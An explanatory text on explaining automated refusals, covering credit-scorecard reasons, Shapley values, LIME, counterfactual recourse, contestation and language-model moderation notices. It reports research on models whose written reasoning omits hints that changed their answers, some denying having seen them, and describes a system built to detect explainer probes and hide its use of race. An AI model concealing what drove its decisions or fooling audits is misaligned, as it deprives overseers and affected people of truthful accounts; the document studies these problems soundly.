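To say which factors cost an applicant most, a lender has to compare her with someone. Suppose it uses the average approved applicant, who earns €3,000 a month, has five years in the job, uses 35% of the card limit and has 0.1 missed payments. Or it could use the best value on each factor: €5,000, ten years, 0% and none. The scorecard's weights then give these losses:

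| Factor | Her value | Points lost against average approved applicant | Points lost against best values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 80% | 36 | 64 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 15 | 40 |
| Monthly net income | €2,400 | 12 | 52 |
| **Total** | | **85.5** | **181** |

Both columns are correct, and each total equals the gap between her score of 589 and the score she is compared with. But the missed payment falls from second place to last when she is compared with the best values instead of the average. This is because she can be at most one missed payment worse than anyone else, while her income is more than four times as far from the best as from the average. A lender that gives two reasons would cite card use and missed payments if it used the average, and card use and income if it used the best values. With the best values, even a third reason wouldn't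 reveal the error.

The CFPB's commentary gives two example methods. A creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. It may also use another method that gives substantially similar results. A creditor that used the best values would have trouble showing that its results were substantially similar if the order of the reasons changed as much as it does here.

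Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with a profile close to the pass mark, because the notice is meant to explain why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and to show her where she fell short. They examine a procedure by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, who considered several comparison profiles but illustrated their method with one at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor, a level few real applicants reach on everything.

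Suppose that applicants who only just pass the loan scorecard average €2,000 a month in income, two years in the job, 70% card use and 0.4 missed payments, for a score of 604. Compared with them, the applicant loses 15 points for the missed payment and 8 for card use, and gains 8 for income. The false missed-payment entry is now the main reason for the score. If most people near the pass mark had missed payments too, the applicant would lose fewer points for it, and it might not be the main reason. A lender should therefore choose the comparison group before it sees any cases, and record its choice.

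The lender could also send the data along with the reasons. Banks in Colorado will have to disclose that data anyway, as Crosman notes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). An applicant who can see "missed payments: 1" doesn't have to rely on the lender's ranking of that factor.

### Shapley values

In the scorecard, a missed payment costs 25 points whatever else is in the file. Many newer credit models are gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. In such a model, the effect of card use can depend on the length of someone's credit history, so the lender can't just multiply a weight by a difference. The usual solution is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the factors:

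φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The terms have these meanings:

- φⱼ is the share of the result that goes to factor j.
- n is the number of factors, four in the scorecard.
- S is a set of factors that doesn't include j, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's average output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the comparison group.
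- The second bracket is the change in that average when factor j also takes the applicant's value.
- The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. Four factors can be arranged in 24 orders. Card use comes first in six of them, so the empty set has a weight of 6/24.

To compute a factor's Shapley value, an analyst switches the factors one at a time from the comparison group's values to the applicant's, notes how much the score changes when that factor is switched, and averages this change over all possible orders. The Shapley values of all the factors always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison group's.

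For a linear model with independent factors, the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. Write the model as f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Switching factor j from its average mⱼ to the applicant's xⱼ changes the output by wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ), whichever factors came before it. All the terms in the second bracket are therefore equal, and the weights in the first bracket add up to 1, so:

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

For card use, this is −0.8 × (80 − 35) = −36, as in the table. A lender that compares scorecard points with an average has already computed Shapley values.

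### When factors are correlated

People who use most of their card limit also tend to miss more payments. When factors are correlated like this, the formula gives different answers depending on how the lender fills in the factors outside S. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) distinguishes two methods. An *interventional* calculation draws the missing factors independently of the known ones, which leaves the result for a linear model unchanged. An *observational* calculation draws them from people who share the known values, so each factor also gets credit for the information it carries about the others.

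Suppose people who use 80% of their limit average 0.5 missed payments instead of 0.1, and people with one missed payment average 65% use of their limit instead of 35%. If card use enters the calculation first, it lowers the score by 36 points directly and by another 10 because it makes missed payments more likely, which leaves 12.5 points for the missed payment. If the missed payment enters first, it lowers the score by 46.5 points and leaves 12 for card use. Averaging the two orders gives 29 points for card use and 29.5 for the missed payment. The missed payment now ranks above card use, although neither the scorecard nor the applicant has changed.

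An observational calculation can even assign points to a factor that the model never uses, such as a postcode that correlates with high card use. A US creditor may disclose only factors it actually scored, so the interventional method is safer for notices. However, that method can create impossible records, such as one whose card balance and limit don't match the stated percentage of the limit used. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and percentage used as one block and replacing them together. The lender must then work out which of the three to name.

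Grouping also affects which reasons make the list. If the scorecard recorded the same missed payment in two columns, each with half the weight, each column would put the applicant 11.25 points below the average approved applicant. Both would rank below income, so the missed payment would drop from the second most important reason to the bottom. The Wells Fargo procedure groups related features before ranking them, as any lender should.

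### Complex models

Shanklin and colleagues show how Shapley values can hide an error when factors work together. Their example measures risk in log odds, where a higher number means default is more likely. A short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's risk by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Overdue debts add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, 2 for each factor, so a notice that gives the top two reasons lists the overdue debts and the inquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would remove the full 4. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

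A lender might instead rank each factor by how the score changes when only that factor changes. This fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither is counted as a reason for the score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. A lender can run both calculations and look closely at cases where the results differ.

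The comparison group matters in complex models too, and in one simulation it affected the leading reason for a refusal far more than errors in the model did. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit files using a risk formula they had written, trained a gradient-boosted model on them, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant in the model's trees. Switching from random to similar applicants changed the leading reason in 32% of cases. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, to remove the model's errors, changed it in only about 7%.

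One applicant, chosen as an example because her main reason shifted so much, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her card limit. When she was compared with the random group, which also used 53% on average, card use didn't count against her and the overdue account was the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had been overdue at some point, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the main reason.

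Comparing someone with similar people works badly when the file contains an error. The false missed payment in the loan applicant's file would place her among people who really had missed one. It would then look normal and might disappear from the reasons for her score.

An accurate reason can also be baffling. When the simulated applicant was compared with the random group, the second-largest factor counting against her was the age of her credit file, which went back more than 24 years. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built in a rule that made newer files less risky when card use was high. If a real model had learned such a pattern and the file's age was a principal reason for the decision, a US lender would have to disclose that reason.

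### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a common alternative to Shapley values. The software makes many randomly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, and the largest terms in that formula serve as the explanation. The user must decide how many factors the formula may contain. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different explanations for the same person. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that LIME was less stable in its experiments than SHAP, a widely used family of programs for computing or estimating Shapley values.

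### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Krishna and colleagues studied how often such methods conflict. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), they found that LIME, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP frequently contradicted one another on four real-world datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the median correlation between the methods' rankings below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

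*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit data. Averaged over 100 test cases, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them quite differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. An applicant who gets at most four reasons could therefore get different ones depending on the method used.

*GRANITE* (2026) gives two main reasons why methods disagree. They divide joint effects differently, and they treat correlated features differently. Neither reason applies to a linear scorecard with independent factors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that many reported conflicts are between methods that measure different things, so there was no reason to expect them to agree. Before treating a conflict as an error, a lender should check that both methods explain the same output and use the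 same comparison group. Even when these differences explain the conflict, the lender still has to choose which question its notice will answer.

Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can also conflict. One common test removes the named factors and checks whether the score changes a lot, while another keeps only those factors and checks whether the score stays about the same. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test should depend on the explanation's purpose.

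A sensible test can still miss what matters to the applicant. Suppose the lender replaces her values for the factors it named with the average approved applicant's values and checks whether she would then be approved. Her score rises to 647.5 if the notice named card use and missed payments, and to 637 if it named card use and income. Both notices pass the test, but the second leaves out the false entry for missed payments.

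The reasons also depend on which model the lender built. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the three most important SHAP features, and in 8% they had none of the three in common. Repeated SHAP runs on a single model gave identical results, so the differences came from the models. Two lenders could therefore refuse the same person and give her accurate but different reasons, leading her to try to fix different things.

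### Deliberately misleading explanations

Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest organisation could exploit a weakness in these methods. Both probe a model with artificial records, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built a discriminatory system with a detector trained to tell the two apart. The system used race or another protected trait to decide real people's cases but switched to a harmless rule for artificial records, so the explanation often pointed to the harmless factor. The trick worked better against LIME than SHAP. An auditor with access to the system could catch it by changing only the protected trait in real records, but the affected person has no such access.

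With the loan scorecard, a lender could keep the missed payment off a two-reason notice just by choosing the best values for comparison, and every number behind the notice would still be correct. So an auditor should also ask who chose the comparison group, when, and whether the lender tried others first.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should avoid most of these problems by using interpretable models, not opaque ones, for serious decisions. She makes this case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). An *interpretable model* is a model a person can follow directly, such as the loan scorecard or a short list of rules. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the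 model, the organisation could use the explanation instead.

Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complicated ones, or nearly so, when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income or past offences. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. She also argues that when many models fit the data equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She warns that data-entry errors are harder to notice in a complicated model, which is the loan applicant's problem. She suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require developers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

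The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), where he argued that careful testing of accuracy matters more than explanation. He pointed out that doctors have long used effective drugs without knowing how they work. His argument is more persuasive for a diagnosis, which a doctor can often check with further tests, than for a loan refusal based on a false entry.

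Rudin's argument also has limits. It is strongest for tables of data and weaker for letters, images or long case files. Good interpretable models take more expert work to build, as she acknowledges, and a company may be reluctant to give up a secret formula it can sell. Even with an interpretable model, someone still has to choose which reasons to give. The loan scorecard is about as simple as a model can be, but the missed payment still ranked first, second or last among the reasons depending on the comparison group. The finding that equally accurate models give different reasons makes it more likely that a simple model will be accurate enough. But it also means that the simple model's reasons are no more the "real" ones than those from the other models.

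For credit, though, Rudin's case for simple models looks strong, because a lender using one doesn't have to choose which reasons to report. It can print the whole calculation, which would show the applicant the missed payment whichever comparison group the lender used.

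## Telling people what would change the decision and what would show it was wrong

A printed calculation shows the loan applicant why the lender refused her, but she still has to work out what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives her that information. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells someone that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. This assumes that all other factors stay the same.

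### The nearest record that passes

Many different changes would turn a refusal into an approval, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. They search for an altered record x′ that solves this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's actual record, and x′ is the altered one.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the altered record, and y′ is the target score.
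- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two records.
- λ is the penalty for missing the target. The software raises it step by step until the altered record scores close enough to y′.

For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes in all the factors after dividing each by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far people typically are from the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

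A change to a factor counts as small if people differ widely on that factor. Measuring distance this way also tends to produce answers that are easier to explain because they alter only a few factors.

With the scorecard, a person can do the search by hand. The applicant needs 11 more points. Suppose the MAD among applicants is €500 for monthly income, 2.5 years for time in the job and 20 percentage points for card use.

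| Single change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Card use from 80% to 66% | 600.2 | 0.7 |
| Years in current job from 2 to 4.2 | 600 | 0.9 |
| Monthly income from €2,400 to €2,950 | 600 | 1.1 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 614 | Undefined |

The last distance is undefined because most applicants have no missed payments, which makes the MAD zero. If the lender divides by a standard deviation of, say, 0.4 instead, the distance is 2.5. Reducing card use is still the nearest change, so a lender that sends only the nearest counterfactual will advise her to pay down her card and won't reveal the false entry.

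The choice of distance measure can also produce nonsensical counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test and race. When they used an ordinary squared distance and allowed only the two recorded values for race, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. The counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

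### Changing one's situation or correcting the record

The search treats all four changes in the table alike, but they mean different things to the applicant. More income, a longer time in the job or lower card use would be a change in her life. Having no missed payments is already true of her, so the lender should have granted the loan at once. With a correct file, she would have passed even at 97% of her card limit. If that limit is €5,000, following the advice to lower her card use would mean repaying €700 to qualify for a loan she should already have.

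*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation by how each bears on the lender's belief that the applicant would not repay. Recourse makes that belief stop being true, while contestation shows that it was false all along. A lender that sends only recourse advice has in effect assumed that its refusal was correct.

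### Advice that a person can follow

If the applicant's file had been accurate, the card advice would be useful, provided she could act on it and the lender later honoured it.

A search for the nearest record may propose a change that nobody can make, such as being younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search for an action:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

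Here a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains only the changes open to a person with record x. She cannot change her age, she can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and her number of credit cards must be a whole number. They measure cost in percentiles of the population. In the version they use for advice, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs more than moving from the 50th to the 55th. For linear models such as the scorecard, standard software finds the lowest-cost set of changes that would reverse the decision, or proves that none exists. In their experiments, it did so within a tenth of a second. Without this proof, a lender whose search finds nothing can't tell the applicant whether she has any way to qualify.

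Developers can remove people's recourse without noticing. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of credit models on the records of 30,000 people, pushing each one harder than the last to use few factors. The models' error rates hardly changed, but the smallest change that would get the median person approved rose from 20 percentiles to 39, and some people lost any way to qualify. The cause was a factor that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest recording only recent defaults, much as the loan scorecard counts missed payments over two years. In another test, they left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move some factor by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 with complete data. A lender can run the same test before it puts a model into use.

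Someone should also read the advice before it is sent to the person. One list that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included going from zero to one payment made 60 to 89 days late. This would have counted in the person's favor under the model, but no lender should recommend it.

The principal reasons in a notice can't replace this advice, because a person may be unable to change the factors that lowered her score most. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes ranking factors by the probability that a random feasible change to each one would lead to approval, and flagging refusals that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

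People also differ in what they can feasibly change. People can generally change their card use, but this applicant may not have €700. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates what a person can change from which changes she would find easier, and warns that general rules can make structural constraints look like personal failings. It quotes Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's worry that the people who most often need recourse may have the least time, money and social connections to use it. Offering several options helps, and Ustun and colleagues produce them by repeating the search, each time ruling out the combinations of factors already found.

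#### Side effects of an action

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual explanation tells people what would have to be different but not how to get there. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short. If only one factor changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which is enough for approval. She therefore needs a raise of $10,000, rather than the $25,000 given by the counterfactual explanation.

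Advice can also fail because following it has side effects. If the loan applicant moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job resets to zero and she loses 10 points, so she needs €3,450 a month instead of €2,950. She also has no reason to wait until she has been in her current job for 4.2 years, because the missed payment will drop out of the two-year count before then.

Karimi and colleagues recommend that lenders look for the action that is easiest for the applicant, after working out how each action would affect the other factors. This requires a causal model of those effects, and lenders rarely have a complete one. But with four factors, a loan officer could list the obvious effects in an afternoon.

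#### When the lender updates its model

The applicant may save for months and then find that the lender has changed its scorecard. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advice itself can cause such a change. For example, an employer's model might favour programmers who have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the employer advised rejected applicants to be more active, many would use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity would then no longer indicate skill, and the next version of the model might ignore it. A degree would still indicate skill because studying for it makes people better programmers.

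Card use has the same weakness. The applicant could get below 66% without repaying anything, by having her limit raised to €6,100. If many people did this, low card use would predict repayment less well and might count for less in an updated scorecard.

König and colleagues tested this in simulations, one of which they fitted to real data on college students' grades. After they retrained the model partly on people who had followed standard counterfactual advice, its acceptance rate for such people fell by nearly 80%. When they restricted the advice to things that cause good grades, the rate did not fall. They had deliberately made the superficial changes easier, so the result shows that such advice can fail badly but doesn't measure how often it does. They recommend advising only actions that improve the person's real qualifications.

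Wachter and colleagues suggest two other remedies. The lender could keep using the old model for people who received the advice, or it could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period. A promise seems better for the applicant, who can't predict how the lender's model will change. The lender takes on some risk, which it can limit by setting an expiry date and promising approval only for real improvements, such as repaying debt.

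### What it takes to contest a decision

Huang and Grote hold that a person contesting a decision needs only information that shows a serious possibility of error. They call this the *triggering standard*, as opposed to the *overturn standard*, which requires enough information to reverse the decision. The lower standard is sensible because the organisation holds most of the evidence, and the person needs a review to get at it.

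They then argue that a typical counterfactual explanation often fails even this test. Any refusal has many true counterfactuals, and which of them would expose an error depends on what went wrong. The organisation usually doesn't know, or it would have fixed the problem. It may also prefer to send a harmless one. Their argument rests on three kinds of error:

- **Discrimination.** "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to ground a challenge. But a model might favour only white men, so that changing race alone or sex alone makes no difference. Someone who wanted to rule out discrimination would have to test every combination, and five yes-or-no characteristics already have 31.
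- **A pattern that doesn't fit the person.** A hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, because vegan diets are often low in iron. He has thalassaemia and tends to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see the mistake.
- **Wrong data.** A bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but nothing ensures that the bank will send that one.

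For wrong data, they recommend that the organisation confirm the record with the person. For the other errors, they would let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker's help. The limit protects the model and other people's data. If the lender answered with exact scores on the loan scorecard, an applicant who knew her own score could work out the starting score and all four weights with four more questions. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less.

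Freiesleben and colleagues set a higher bar. They ask what evidence should make a lender reverse its decision by its own standards, and their argument runs as follows:

1. A lender commits itself to approving people whose chance of repaying, given the true facts about them, is above some level.
2. In practice it relies on a model's estimate of that chance and on the facts in its files, and either can be wrong.
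3. If an error leads to a different decision from the one the lender's own standard requires, the lender should reverse it.
4. Common explanation methods describe how the model behaves for records close to the person's. If that behaviour conflicts with a sound intuition, the model must be wrong somewhere nearby, but it may still be right about her.
5. She therefore needs other evidence.

A decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant who requested 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, but the refusal could still be right and the approval of the larger request wrong. The same problem arises with LIME, which might show that asking for more raises the predicted chance of repayment for records close to this applicant's. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so finding one in a similar case is only weak evidence that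 a particular refusal was wrong.

They name three kinds of evidence that can do more. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender could have built 100 such models, of which 30 would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her. At least 30 of the models are wrong about her, whichever answer is right, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. But that is the chance before anyone knows which model the lender picked. It doesn't follow that a refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because refusing her may be the right answer. Such disagreement seems a good reason to review a decision but a weak reason to reverse it.

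The other two are more decisive. The person can prove that the lender used a wrong value and that the right one would change the outcome. Or she can offer relevant facts that the model never considered, such as the vegan's thalassaemia or, for a student accused of cheating, earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that such facts are hard to handle in practice, because the lender has no model that includes them and the two sides have to negotiate over how much the new facts should count.

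### Trying both accounts on the false missed payment

The loan applicant's case supports Huang and Grote's warning about wrong data. The counterfactuals about card use and income are true but would not help her find the error. She would notice it from the one about missed payments, but the lender has no reason to choose that one over the others. Asking her to confirm the record is more reliable, and it is easy with only four values. With thousands, she would have to check them all without knowing which ones mattered. Counterfactuals can narrow that search, as Wachter and colleagues say.

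Freiesleben and colleagues are also right that looking for odd behaviour in the model wouldn't help her. LIME would show that income and time in the job count in an applicant's favour while card use and missed payments count against them, as anyone would expect. Comparing equally good models wouldn't help either, since the lender would run them all on the same false record.

Their argument about wrong values fits her case. Her bank statements prove that she missed no payments, and the scorecard gives 614 for the corrected record. The lender cannot dispute that the refusal was wrong without casting doubt on its own scorecard. But the 614 is a counterfactual, the score she would have received if her record had been correct, so explanations play a larger part in contesting decisions than the paper's title suggests. She needs the counterfactual to show that the error changed the decision. If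 she had originally scored 570, correcting the same entry would have raised her score only to 595, and the refusal would have stood.

Her case also shows why the two standards should stay separate. She says she paid on time, and the entry decided the outcome, which is enough to trigger a review. The bank statements should then overturn the refusal. A lender that demands the statements before reviewing the case is applying the overturn standard too early.

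### A model refusal notice

The lender could write the following notice without knowing that the entry is false. The notice both explains the decision and justifies it by a norm, two things Diakopoulos distinguishes. The left-hand column contains the full notice.

| Sentence in the notice | What it is for |
|---|---|
| We have refused your loan application of 3 March. | Understanding: it states the decision plainly. |
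| A computer calculated your score, and no member of staff considered your case. | Understanding: she learns that nobody has yet checked anything. |
| You scored 589, and we lend only from 600 because too many past borrowers below that score did not repay. | Understanding, and contesting the rule: she can dispute the reason for the cut-off. |
| You started with 620 points, gained 48 for a monthly income of €2,400 and 10 for two years in your job, and lost 64 for using 80% of your card limit and 25 for one missed payment. | Understanding, and contesting the facts: she can check every value. |
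| You gave us the income and job details, and the credit bureau named below supplied the rest, including a payment due in October on your card ending 4417. | Contesting: she knows whom to ask and which statement to look for. |
| If any of this is wrong, please tell us before you follow the advice below. | Contesting: it keeps her from spending money because of an error. |
| Without the missed payment, you would have scored 614 and we would have approved the loan. | Contesting: it shows that this entry decided the outcome. |
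| If you tell us that you made the payment on time, a member of staff will review your case. | Contesting: it sets the triggering standard, which her word alone meets. |
| We will approve the loan if a bank statement or a correction from the bureau confirms it. | Contesting: it sets the overturn standard. |
| You can also send us relevant facts that the score leaves out, such as a guarantor. | Contesting: it invites evidence that the scorecard never considered. |
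| If our figures are right, you can qualify by repaying €700 of your card balance or by earning €2,950 a month in your current job. | Recourse: it offers two options, described as actions, and allows for the effect of changing jobs. |
| If you do either by 30 September and your other figures are no worse, we will approve a new application, even if we have changed our scorecard by then. | Recourse: she can rely on the advice. |

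The corrections come before the advice because a reader who saw the advice first might repay the €700 and never check the record. The lender can generate the sentence about the missed payment automatically by testing how the decision would change if each unfavourable entry from the bureau were wrong.

This notice discloses the whole scorecard. A lender with good reason to keep its scorecard secret could leave out the points and scores but still include the four values, their sources and the outcome of correcting the missed payment. If its model uses hundreds of factors, the lender could list the principal reasons and the entries that would have reversed the decision had they been different. It could also give her access to the full record and let her ask a limited number of "what if" questions.

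## Explaining refusals and suspensions when a language model decides

A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can show the whole calculation, but a platform that suspends an account based on a language model's output has no such calculation to show, and neither does an employer that uses a language model to sort job applications.

Chatbot providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add a separate *classifier*, a program that sorts text or images into categories and can block a request before the chatbot answers. Social media platforms use classifiers to score posts for things like nudity or fraud, and language models to compare posts with the written rules. Employers can give a language model a job description and CVs and have it rank the applicants.

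*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms had filed about their moderation decisions, and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of these decisions automatically. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesman said Meta's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff. Many people are still wrongly banned, and they need to know what they are accused of.

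A language model has weights as well, often billions of them, but none corresponds to a factor like missed payments. The software cuts a text into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and repeatedly combines these lists, so the effect of a word depends on the words around it. "Shoot" means something different in a threat than in a message to a wedding photographer. An analyst could still compute Shapley values for the words in a post. But if a platform told someone that "shoot" made up 40% of her score, she wouldn't learn which rule she had supposedly broken or how the system had misread her.

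### Why a model's own account may be wrong

The platform could ask the model to explain its decision. The model will give a fluent explanation, often in the language of the platform's rules. But it generates the explanation like any other text, by predicting likely words, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches what led to the decision. A chatbot's explanation is even less reliable if a separate classifier blocked the request, because the chatbot may have no information about what the classifier did.

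Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. Since these steps feed into the answer, they might be a better guide to how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

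Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Some prompts hinted at an answer, either because the user suggested it or because the correct option in every worked example was (A). When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint. In another test, the models read ambiguous stories about two people and often picked the one who fitted a stereotype, justifying the choice with details from the story without mentioning the stereotype. An employer that relies on a model's written reasons for rejecting an applicant likewise risks missing what influenced the decision.

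Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

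Results from 2026 are more mixed. In hint tests on open-weight models, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall faithfulness rate of either 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on how the reasoning was judged. Because the two ways of judging give such different results, the rise since 2025 is not reliable evidence of progress. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's reasoning and its final answer can diverge. A platform that passes on only the final answer may therefore lose information in the reasoning.

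Researchers also disagree about what the hint tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, while *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the view in its title. It seems that an account can leave something out and still describe real steps, but an omission matters a great deal in a notice because people can't dispute a factor they haven't heard of.

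The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether one model could better predict what another would do in a slightly altered case if it saw the other's explanation of its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, correcting from about a ninth to about a third of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. They therefore contain information that an investigator could use as leads. But most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong, so the explanations are a poor basis for telling someone why she lost her account.

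*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they do.

### What a platform can truthfully say

A platform can write an accurate notice without knowing what happened inside the model. Proper records will show which rule the system applied, which post or behaviour triggered it, which steps were automatic, and what evidence the system received. The platform must not claim more than these records show. For example, it can write "The system received your last ten posts and one report from another user" if the log shows this, but not "We suspended you because of the report", because a list of inputs doesn't show what caused the decision.

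Meta gave a fairly specific explanation in October 2026, after its security system mistakenly suspended the No Kings Coalition's Instagram account during nationwide demonstrations in the US. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a Meta executive wrote that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had accessed profiles, posts and hashtags at roughly four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic. The coalition could check this against its own activity that Saturday. But the explanation came a day later in a social media post, and few people who lose an account can expect that much attention.

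### Rerunning the case with one fact changed

To say which fact made a difference to the decision, the platform has to run the case again with that fact changed, as researchers do when they add a hint to a question to see whether the model's answer changes.

Consider an invented knife maker who posts: "Finished the Widowmaker today. Hand-forged, 20 cm, €90, message me." The platform bans the sale of weapons but allows kitchen knives. Its language model labels the post a weapon sale, and the platform removes it and suspends her account. In fact, the Widowmaker is a chef's knife. The platform could investigate as follows:

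1. Save everything the system received, including the post, the rule, the instructions and any account history, along with the model version and settings. Otherwise nobody can repeat the case later.
2. Run the unchanged case 20 times, since a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose it bans the post every time. If it had banned the post only 11 times, a human should decide the case.
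3. Change one fact and leave the rest alone. The exceptions written into the rule are good candidates, and software can insert them automatically. Here it adds the words "chef's knife".
4. Run the changed case 20 times. Suppose the system now allows the post 19 times.
5. Report this as a finding about the system. It shows that the missing detail mattered, but not whether the knife is in fact a weapon.

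A small difference, such as a drop from 12 bans to 9, could easily be chance. As with credit factors, changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause when two phrases are each enough to trigger a ban. Rewording a post may change its tone as well as the fact being tested. Because the platform chooses which facts to test, it should set the list before it sees the case.

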